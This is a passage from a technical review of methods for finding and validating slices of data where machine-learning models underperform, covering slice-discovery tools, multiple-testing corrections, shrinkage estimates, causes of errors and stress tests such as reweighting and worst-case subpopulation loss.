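$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where *z* is the model's raw score for answering "yes" or "no". GH-ESD takes the objects with *c* above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It moves a window along the sorted list and, in each window, fits a straight line to the errors. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

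This test is easy to pass because it needs only one steep window, and GH-ESD allows windows of five objects. If five objects had scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and only the last was an error, the slope would be 10, which is 50 times the cutoff. The developers also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation between score and error. It did about as well in their tests and is a safer choice for small groups.

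For those tests, three researchers defined 42 weak slices from the real errors of five models on about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the matching objects. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags each object with attributes and then searches combinations of tags like columns in a table. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, and 74% of them matched a known weakness. HiBug2 produced 3,666, and 36% matched. Before scoring, the researchers corrected every prediction outside the known slices, which removed the background errors that make the task difficult in practice.

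GH-ESD scored 0.62 when it used only the language model's general knowledge, and 0.21 when it used only hypotheses from the images. General knowledge helps with rare conditions because a language model can suggest a condition even when the data has few examples of it. For example, one hypothesis was that detectors fail on cars heavily hidden by trees. The data had too few such cars to test this, but a developer who saw the hypothesis would know which images to collect.

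### Separating misread images from rare combinations

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model. This kind of network first predicts which concepts are present in an image, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE takes the validation images that the network got wrong and selects the concepts that most affect its answers. It then groups images that share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For each group, it lists the concepts that best distinguish the group and whether the network predicted them correctly.

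If a listed concept is wrong, the network misread the image, but if all the concepts are correct and the label is wrong, the network failed to combine them correctly, usually because that combination was rare in training. The team tested this with images of two handwritten digits that the network had to add, colouring 90% of the pairs of 1s red. CB-SLICE found a group of uncoloured pairs in which the network had recognised the digits but still got the sum wrong. Each digit was common in other pairs, and only the uncoloured combination was rare, like snow at night in the driving dataset.

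Across four datasets and two versions of the network, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, Domino's from 0.41 to 0.86, and Spotlight's from 0 to 0.20. But Spotlight scored 79% on SpotCheck, so these scores depend heavily on the test.

The comparison also favoured CB-SLICE because its training labels included the planted attributes, such as hair colour or the background behind a bird, whereas Domino and Spotlight had to work from embeddings. A developer with concept labels could also put them in a table and search it with SliceLine, although that would not separate misread images from failures to combine concepts.

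CB-SLICE groups only errors, so its groups also can't show the error rate. In a dataset of birds, it found groups of landbirds that the network had mistaken for waterbirds, but the network correctly classified about 80% of the landbirds photographed on water. One group suggested that size was another cause. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds, so a medium-sized landbird was unusual.

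### Spending a small labelling budget

Errors that share a cause can be hard to group automatically. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person can see that both mistakes may come from associating cold places with the north.

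One method starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside a slice. It trains a small classifier to recognise the slice from a language model's internal features, asks the person to label the examples the classifier is least certain about, and retrains the classifier with those labels.

The team tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using features from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For a slice defined by readers' "disagree" reactions, the best classifier was 85.8% accurate with labels for 250 of 12,504 comments. A simpler classifier reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels, and 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the features into a list of mostly zeros. Slices of comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because those comments share more words.

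An accuracy of 85.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 15% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate. People had also defined the slices in advance, so the experiment measured how little effort it takes to find more members of a known slice, not whether the method can find an unknown weakness.

The method's few starting examples matter most when a condition is rare. If only five of the 12,504 comments belonged to a slice, a random sample of 250 would usually include none of them.

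### When a condition has only five examples

Suppose five of the 5,000 images in a validation set show a cyclist on a snowy night, and the model gets all five wrong. Someone who already suspected this weakness would have strong evidence of it, but the grouping methods would have trouble finding it.

| Method | What happens to the five images |
|---|---|
| Spotlight | Its area must cover at least 100 images, so the five make up at most 5% of it |
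| Domino | Five images are too few to estimate the centre and spread of a group in 128 dimensions |
| PlaneSpot | As a separate group they would score 5, the same as 500 images with 50 errors |
| InfEmbed | They fall short of the minimum of 25 used in the ImageNet test |
| GH-ESD | They fill a single window of the smallest allowed size |

If the five images have a loss of 3 and the other 95 in Spotlight's area have a loss of 0.3, the average is 0.435. Any area of 100 images with an average loss of 0.5 would rank higher. Lowering the minimum size would let the five images stand out, along with many small groups of unrelated errors.

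Collecting more examples works better, but if the condition makes up 0.1% of cases, a developer would need about 100,000 randomly chosen images to get 100 examples. Developers can instead use an embedding model such as CLIP to search unlabelled images for ones that match a written description, and label only those. They can also generate new images of the condition. Both methods require someone to have thought of the condition first.

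### When the embedding leaves out the property

More examples do not help if the embedding does not represent the property that causes the errors. Suppose an embedding of chest X-rays reflects the patient's size and position but not whether they have a chest drain. Images with and without drains would be mixed together, and every group of images showing collapsed lungs would have roughly the same error rate. Giving errors more weight would group the missed cases together, but a description based on the same embedding could not mention drains.

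SpotCheck gives a milder example of this problem. All four methods were less likely to find slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Training a network to detect a square wherever it appears does little to make it retain the square's position.

Developers can repeat the search with several embeddings, since one may represent a property that another leaves out. They can also have an expert look through the errors directly, as the radiologist did with the collapsed lungs.

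## Checking that a weak slice is real and finding its cause

A search for weak slices nearly always returns candidates, some of which look weak only by chance. Developers need to rule out chance before spending money on a fix. They also need to know why the model fails on a real weak slice, because collecting more data fixes only some failures.

### How much a few cases can show

If a model makes 10 errors on the 20 cases in a slice, its measured error rate there is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. The method used to calculate this interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. With 100 errors in 200 cases, the interval would run from 43% to 57%.

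Small slices are common even in large test sets. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 of the women are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gives 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide a failure.

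A handful of cases can still be convincing if the failure is severe. For example, when a model gets all five images of cyclists on snowy nights wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate on such images runs from 48% to 100%. A model with a true error rate of 5% would get all five wrong about once in three million tries.

That calculation assumes the five images are independent. If they are frames from one drive, they are closer to a single observation. The speech recordings that Herlihy and colleagues also analysed are grouped in a similar way, with 4,282 snippets from 105 speakers. Developers should count drives or speakers as well as images or snippets before they trust an interval.

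### Testing many slices at once

A test at the 5% level flags a harmless slice about one time in 20, so a developer who tests 1,000 harmless slices will get about 50 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so a p-value cutoff of 0.05 becomes 0.00005 for 1,000 slices. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses. For example, if each slice has 20 cases and the model's usual error rate is 5%, it takes four errors to flag a slice without the correction and seven with it. A slice with a true error rate of 25% would have at least four errors 77% of the time, but at least seven only 21% of the time.

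Developers who can tolerate a few false alarms can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the false discovery rate the developer will accept. It then flags the *k* slices with the smallest p-values. Suppose *q* is 10% and 40 of the 1,000 slices have p-values of 0.004 or less. If all 1,000 were harmless, chance would produce about four p-values that small. So about four of the 40 flagged slices, or 10%, are probably false alarms.

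Overlapping slices share many rows, so their tests depend on each other, and the procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every form of dependence. *SubROC* therefore uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which is valid under any dependence but makes the cutoffs about 7.5 times stricter for 1,000 tests.

A slice can also be significantly worse than average by an amount too small to matter. Cherian and Candès (2023) therefore test for a minimum gap in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They checked the risk scores in the COMPAS data for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. Because some difference was bound to appear among so many groups, they tested whether each group's false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, and held the false discovery rate at 10%.

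Slice Finder can't easily use the Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections because the number of slices it will test isn't known in advance. Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of error probability, such as 0.05. Each test risks part of this budget, which is lost if the result isn't significant, and each discovery adds some back. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen share of the expected number of all discoveries.

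The order of the tests then matters. Slice Finder tests large slices first and uses its whole budget on each test, because it assumes that most real weaknesses will appear early. Taken literally, this policy means that a single failed test leaves no budget for later slices, which include the rare ones. A search for rare failures should keep some of the budget for those later tests.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

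Even after a developer corrects the p-values, the error rates measured on the worst-looking slices tend to be too high. Suppose the developer divides 20,000 cases into 1,000 slices of 20, and the model's true error rate is 5% on every slice. The slice with the most errors will usually have five or six, so its error rate will appear to be 25% or 30%. Error rates are also exaggerated, though less so, for slices that really are weak. When several slices are about equally weak, the one with the highest measured error rate probably ranks first because of an unlucky sample.

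The usual remedy is to search one half of the test data and measure the error rate on the other half. The harmless slice that had five or six errors will average one error in 20 new cases. Splitting also reduces the number of tests. If the developer tests only ten slices on the second half, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.005 instead of 0.00005.

SubROC splits its data this way. To test a slice, it draws 1,000 random groups from the second half, each with the same size and the same mix of positive and negative cases as the slice, and counts how many of them the model does at least as badly on. With 1,000 draws, it can't measure p-values much below 0.001, so a developer who wants to confirm many slices would need more draws.

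The slice definition has to stay fixed once the second half of the data is in use. If someone adjusts it after seeing results on that half, that half has become part of the search. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes a method that fits a rule for slice membership on the discovery data, freezes it, and then evaluates it on an untouched split. *Measurement Under Selection* accepts candidates from any search method, including Domino and Spotlight, on the same condition.

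Splitting the data leaves too little for rare conditions, since five images become two or three. A developer can instead keep the data together and estimate how bad the worst slice would look by chance. One way is to shuffle the errors among the rows, rerun the whole search, record the worst slice, and repeat many times. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) uses a similar check for groups of patients, comparing them with a distribution of false discoveries from 1,000 runs. This check helps show whether a slice is real, but the slice's measured error rate will still be too high.

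Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for every slice at once, including the worst. They repeatedly resample the test set with replacement (the bootstrap), record the largest deviation across all slices each time, and set the margin from the 95th percentile of those deviations. In one demonstration, a model gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The team checked 1,275 intervals of an input that ran from 0 to 5. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1.

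These bounds are much less useful for rare slices. Deviations in tiny groups are so erratic that the method has to damp them, which makes the margins for those groups very wide. In that demonstration, the damping applied to slices with less than 1% of the data. By the paper's formula, it makes the margin for a slice with 0.1% of the data about 32 times as wide.

### Borrowing information from related slices

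If more cases are unavailable, an estimate for a small slice can draw on the other slices. A simple version, called empirical Bayes, pulls each slice's measured error rate towards the average:

$$\hat{\mu}_a = \bar{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_a}\,(Z_a - \bar{\mu})$$

Here *Z_a* is the measured rate on slice *a*, *n_a* is its number of cases, and μ̄ is the average across slices. τ² is the variance of the true rates between slices, and σ² is the variance of individual cases.

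Suppose the true error rates across slices average 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A slice with 5 errors in 20 cases has a measured rate of 25%, but its adjusted estimate is 13%. A slice with 125 errors in 500 cases has the same measured rate, but its adjusted estimate is 24% because it has much more evidence. The adjustment also counteracts the selection effect, since it moves extreme results from small slices the most.

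The formula can hide the kind of failure a developer is looking for. It would estimate an 18% error rate for the five snowy-night images, even though the model got all five wrong. The formula assumes that all slices are broadly alike, so it takes a lot of evidence to move one slice's estimate far from the rest.

Herlihy and colleagues borrow information more selectively. They fit a regression that predicts each group's score from its individual attributes, such as age and ethnicity, from averages such as the number of recent hospital visits, and from a term specific to that group. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data does not support. For cyclists on snowy nights, such a regression could use every image that shows snow, night or a cyclist. The term for the combination would matter only if the model did worse than those conditions together would suggest.

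To test this, they treated the results on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions, and estimated each group's performance from each sample. The regression's estimates were much closer to the truth than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it. The regression's intervals contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones, roughly the gain from having 56% more data. An older approach, *Model-based metrics* (2021), gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the truth too often.

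The regression can also test whether performance differs between groups at all. For patients whom the model failed to flag before they were readmitted, the test detected no difference. Herlihy and colleagues warn that the samples were too small for this result to show that the model treats the groups equally.

### Whether people describe the weakness correctly

A developer who wants to collect more data for a slice of images usually has to describe the slice in words, and the description can be wrong even if the errors in the slice are real.

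In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people correctly identify where a model fails. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took the top four slices from each method for each object, 40 in all. As a baseline, they made 20 more sets of images by picking the model's errors at random.

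The 15 participants were computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each slice came from. For each slice, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked and described one group of images on which they thought the model did badly. Three people described each slice, producing 180 descriptions.

The team then used CLIP to search for test images that matched each description, and confirmed the matches by eye. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison set of images of the same object. They excluded descriptions with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

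In the main check, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. The team repeated the check with two other ways of choosing the images:

| Check | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main check, against the 100 images that best match the object's name | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Same matching images, against every image of the object | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
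| Different CLIP search, against every image of the object | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order of the three sources was the same each time, but the percentages depended heavily on which images were used. The network found broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP matched best to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. The main check would therefore count a group with 65% accuracy as a weakness, even though that is higher than the network's accuracy on all the broccoli images.

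In the main check, Domino's lead over random errors was unlikely to be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's could plausibly have been. The comparison is less certain than it looks because each slice has three descriptions, which aren't independent of each other. The matching images also came from the same test set as the slices, so some of the errors used to form a slice could also be counted as evidence for it.

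The three people who described each slice often disagreed about what it showed. Their descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

How well a description fitted the images did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods tend to select images with errors. A slice might show 20 giraffes behind trees, most of which the network missed, even though it finds most giraffes behind trees. This is the selection effect again, and a developer can catch it by testing the description on new images chosen without regard to errors.

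The matching of images to a group's description also has to be reliable. *GH-ESD* points out that a group can have a high error rate because a program matched the wrong images to it.

### Possible causes of a real weakness

Once a slice holds up, the developer can look for the cause. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error on each group into three parts:

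$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can be split into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from differences between copies of the model trained on different samples of data. Bias is the gap between the copies' typical answer and the best possible answer from the same inputs. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible answer.

Suppose the copies predict star ratings for a certain kind of book. Readers give these books 4 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The copies predict 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.25 from noise, 0.16 from bias and 0.09 from variance, or 0.50 in total. More data could remove the variance but not the noise. (For yes-or-no answers, variance can sometimes reduce the error, because when most copies are wrong, the ones that disagree are right.)

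The three parts suggest different remedies. Chen and colleagues recommend more examples for variance, a more suitable model for bias, and additional inputs for noise. In practice, a developer has to separate several causes:

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Copies trained on different samples disagree | More examples of the slice |
| Misleading correlation | Copies agree on a wrong answer, and it changes with an irrelevant clue | Examples in which the clue and the answer don't go together |
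| Model too simple | The model also fails on its training examples from the slice | A more flexible model |
| Wrong labels | Experts who recheck the cases agree with the model | Corrected labels |
| Missing inputs | Experts do well only with information the model lacks | Recording that information |
| Ambiguity | Experts disagree even with all the information | None, except passing such cases to a person |

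Copies of a model can agree even when they had too little training data, as FourCastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Lee showed. Variance between the copies reveals a shortage only if some of their training samples include the missing cases.

Noise is also hard to measure. On US census data, Chen and colleagues used one method to estimate that even the best model would misjudge the incomes of 10% to 19% of men and 4% to 7% of women. Another method gave upper limits of 4.0% and 2.7%. Both methods suggest that men's incomes may be harder to predict, but their estimates don't overlap for either group. Comparing two models on the same slice is easier because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

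### Learning curves for a slice

A developer can also train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot its error on the slice. Chen and colleagues fit such curves with the formula

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the level that the error approaches. Suppose the error on a slice is 30% with 100 examples, 22% with 400 and 18% with 1,600. These points fit a curve with β = 0.5 and δ = 14%. Another 4,800 examples would reduce the error to 16%, and no amount of similar data would take it below 14%. The remaining error could come from bias, noise or both, and the curve can't separate them.

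On the census data, the model missed high earners more often among women than among men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The team suggests recording more detailed job categories for managers.

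A model that used clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die gave different results. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". The learning curves suggested that more records would not necessarily help, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding inputs such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. Rarity was a poor predictor of error here, since Hispanic patients made up only about 3% of the data but had the lowest error rate overall.

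Fitted curves are unreliable far beyond the data. In a third case, the team predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. The curves approached a squared error of 0.0011 for books by men and 0.0013 for books by women. Such nearly perfect prediction is implausible, because two readers can write similar reviews and give different ratings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that δ is often hard to estimate. The direction of the curve over the next few thousand examples is more trustworthy than its end point.

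### Testing the cause with a repair

The most direct test is to add examples of the slice, retrain the model and see whether it improves on the slice. As in the FourCastNet experiment, the developer needs a control, here a model retrained with the same number of additional examples chosen at random. Each version needs several training runs because results vary. The developer should also test the old and new models on the same held-out cases. Otherwise, a slice that scored badly partly by chance will seem to improve even if retraining didn't help.

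The book reviews come closest to such a test. Only 18% were of books by women, and the model's squared error was 0.358 on those and 0.224 on the rest. Adding reviews in the existing proportions reduced both errors but left a gap. Chen and colleagues then fixed the number of training reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below both 0.358 and the error for books by men. They conclude that collecting more reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap.

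However, the experiment used no newly collected reviews. The full training set already had about 1,900 reviews of books by women and roughly 8,700 of books by men. So the improvement over 0.358 came from leaving out most of the reviews of men's books, or from switching to a different type of model, and not from having more reviews of women's books. This suggests that training on so many reviews of men's books had made the model worse on women's books. The drawback is that the model had far fewer reviews of men's books to learn from.

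The same distinction applies to collapsed lungs. Adding X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain would give the model more examples of such cases and also weaken the correlation between drains and the diagnosis, so an improvement wouldn't show which change helped. To find out, a developer could remove some of the drained cases without adding undrained ones. If the model then improved on undrained cases, the misleading correlation must have been at least part of the cause.

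Training a separate model for the weak group removes the larger group's influence, but it also prevents the model from learning patterns the two groups share from the larger group's data. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both groups because each model had less data.

Worst-group training keeps one model but changes its goal. Instead of minimising the average loss, it minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

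$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

How much worst-group training hurts the other groups depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose the right answer is 0 for 99% of cases and 1 for the other 1%, and no input distinguishes them. Ordinary training with squared error leads the model to predict 0.01 for every case, so the error is 0.0001 on the large group and 0.98 on the small one. Worst-group training leads it to predict 0.5 for every case, so the error is 0.25 on both. The average error rises from about 0.01 to 0.25.

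If the inputs do distinguish the groups, a flexible model can fit both, possibly with little loss of accuracy. If error on the slice then falls on both training and held-out cases, the slice probably had enough data, but the larger group outweighed it. If error falls only on the training cases, the model has probably memorised a few examples and needs more.

Worst-group training is a poor choice when the weak group's error is mostly noise, because training will keep emphasising cases where the model can't improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, equalising their expected errors requires either additional information or a model with more bias or variance than the best possible one. Equal scores can therefore mean that the model got worse on the group it used to handle well.

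Fixing one weak slice can also make the model worse on others. Johnson and colleagues cite research on image models in which reducing the effect of one misleading clue strengthened the effect of others. Developers therefore need to rerun the tests on every slice they care about, including those where the model previously did well.

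## Building stress tests by reweighting data and creating new cases

A search for weak slices can only use existing test cases. If only a few of them show a rare condition, developers can give those more weight, but if none do, developers have to create new cases. Both methods produce a stress test, which evaluates a model under deliberately difficult or unusual conditions.

### Models that tie on the usual test

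Stress tests can separate models that look identical on ordinary test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The team also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. Those copies differed only in the last stage of training.

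The table gives each network's average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are at the most intense of five levels. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
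| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

About 95% of the ResNet-50 copies score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary images but between 15% and 24% on pixelated ones, assuming the copies' accuracies follow a bell curve. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have picked the better copies in advance. Accuracy on one corruption was also a poor guide to accuracy on another.

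D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where many different models do equally well on the training data and the usual test. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then decides which one the developer gets.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" shows that even a very simple model can fit the same data with different parameters that lead to very different predictions. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and *D* separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days fits the data as well as a β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days. The predicted share of the population infected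 at the peak is about 5% with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

Unlike underspecification, a misleading correlation in the data tends to give every copy of a model the same fault. For example, testing on images without chest drains will expose a reliance on drains, but comparing copies will not.

### Three ways to stress a model

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. A stratified test scores the model separately on different parts of the ordinary test data, as in the search for weak slices. The team tested 10 copies of a model that recognises skin conditions this way, dividing the images by skin type. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for this on one type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but a plausible one on another, with 437 images (p = 0.29).

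A shifted test changes the mix of inputs or how they were collected. In one such test, researchers ran 10 copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on 287 images from a type of camera absent from its training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on those images than on the 3,712 images in the standard test. Two copies whose probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras behaved quite differently on the new one.

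A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. They then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Some versions relied heavily on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a version's similarity judgments and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the versions' scores on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

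### Giving rare cases more weight

The cheapest shifted test reuses the existing data in different proportions. Suppose a bank tests its default model on 10,000 loan records, of which 100 come from recession-like conditions. The model is wrong on 20% of those 100 and on 4% of the others, so its overall error rate is 4.16%. To estimate its error rate if half of all loans faced such conditions, the bank gives each record a weight *wᵢ* and calculates

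$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *ℓᵢ* is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The 100 recession-like records share half the weight, and the other 9,900 share the rest. Each recession-like record then counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one, and the weighted error rate is 12%.

That figure is much less certain than an average over 10,000 records, because half of it comes from only 100. Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give a similarly precise average:

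$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{100 \times 0.005^2 + 9{,}900 \times (0.5/9{,}900)^2} \approx 396$$

The formula assumes the losses vary equally in both groups. Here they vary more among the recession-like records, so the standard error is 2 percentage points, slightly larger than 396 records would normally give. The original 4.16% has a standard error of 0.2 points.

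With only five recession-like records, the effective sample size would be 20. If the bank had no such records, it couldn't give them more weight, so it would need to get some from elsewhere or invent them.

The effective sample size can also overstate the amount of evidence. If all 100 records come from the same recession, they describe only that one, and the next may differ. Reweighting assumes that borrowers with the same recorded attributes behave the same way in good times and bad. But an unemployed borrower may find work within a month in a good year and not for a year in a recession, and reweighting records from good years cannot reproduce that difference.

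### The worst group of a given size

The bank in this example chose which records to emphasise. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids that choice by calculating the highest average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the cases. The user chooses α and the attributes *Z* that can define a subpopulation, such as age, race or the year of a satellite image.

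Suppose the model's expected loss is 0.05 on 90% of cases, 0.20 on 8% and 0.60 on 2%. The average is 0.073. The worst 5% of cases consists of the whole 2% group and 3% from the middle group, so its average loss is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.03 \times 0.20}{0.05} = 0.36$$

The same calculation gives 0.60 for the worst 2% and 0.28 for the worst 10%. When there are many different levels of loss, a more convenient form is

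$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\;0)\big]\right\}$$

where μ(*Z*) is the expected loss for cases with attributes *Z*. The minimum occurs when η is the loss at the edge of the worst group. In the example, that is 0.20, and the formula gives 0.20 + (0.02 × 0.40)/0.05 = 0.36 again.

A user who can't settle on α can instead set the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest subpopulation share at which the model stays within that limit. A smaller share means a more robust model. With a limit of 0.25, the share in the example is 11.5%, so the model's average loss is at most 0.25 on every subpopulation that makes up at least 11.5% of cases, but could be higher on a smaller one.

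The method has to use the expected loss, not the losses on individual cases. If a model makes random mistakes on 5% of cases, the worst 5% of individual cases would be all its mistakes. Their error rate would be 100%, but they wouldn't show where the model is weak.

But the expected loss can't be observed directly, because each case gives only one loss. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from *Z*, and use its predictions to select the worst cases in the rest. They then use the actual losses to correct errors in those predictions. If the second model predicts an average loss of 0.36 for the selected cases but the actual average is 0.30, the corrected estimate is 0.30. As with weak slices, the same data should not be used both to select a group and to measure its loss.

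### What the worst-case loss found in medicine and satellite images

Li and colleagues applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. They suggest setting α at 5%, because the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up about that share of the data. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, even on the worst 5%, where all four models had losses up to six times the average.

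A second experiment tested whether the worst-case loss could help choose a model for future data. Li and colleagues used four models trained to recognise 62 types of building and land use in satellite images. They calculated each model's worst-case loss on 11,483 images from the same years as the training data, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Loss, earlier images | Loss, later images | Loss, later images of Africa | Accuracy, later images of Africa |
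|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

On the earlier images, all four models were about 60% accurate, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT, a model built on CLIP, had the lowest worst-case loss and did best on the later images. Its lead over DenseNet IRM was small overall but large in Africa. This is encouraging but weak evidence for using worst-case loss, because the comparison included only four models and earlier studies had already found CLIP unusually robust.

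The method is less suited to very rare conditions. In the example, the worst 5% has an average loss of 0.36, though it includes a 2% group with a loss of 0.60. Lowering α would reveal the smaller group, but Li and colleagues show that the upper bound on the estimate's error grows in proportion to 1/α. If α is 0.1% and the test set has 5,000 cases, the worst group contains only five cases.

The result can also be hard to interpret. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which examined patient subgroups, points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups. The worst-scoring group may simply have the noisiest data. None of the training methods it tested consistently outperformed ordinary training on the worst group, so measuring poor worst-case performance does not guarantee that anyone can improve it.

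### Adding noise to real records

When the data has too few examples to reweight, developers can alter real ones. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe how the bank Wells Fargo's model-risk team does this with tables of data. For each numeric attribute *j*, they calculate

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j + b\,\sigma_j\,\varepsilon_j$$

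Here σ*ⱼ* is the attribute's standard deviation, ε*ⱼ* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and *b* sets the size of the change. If borrowers' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and *b* is 5%, the typical change is half a year.

The team makes *K* altered versions of each record and measures how much the prediction ŷ moves:

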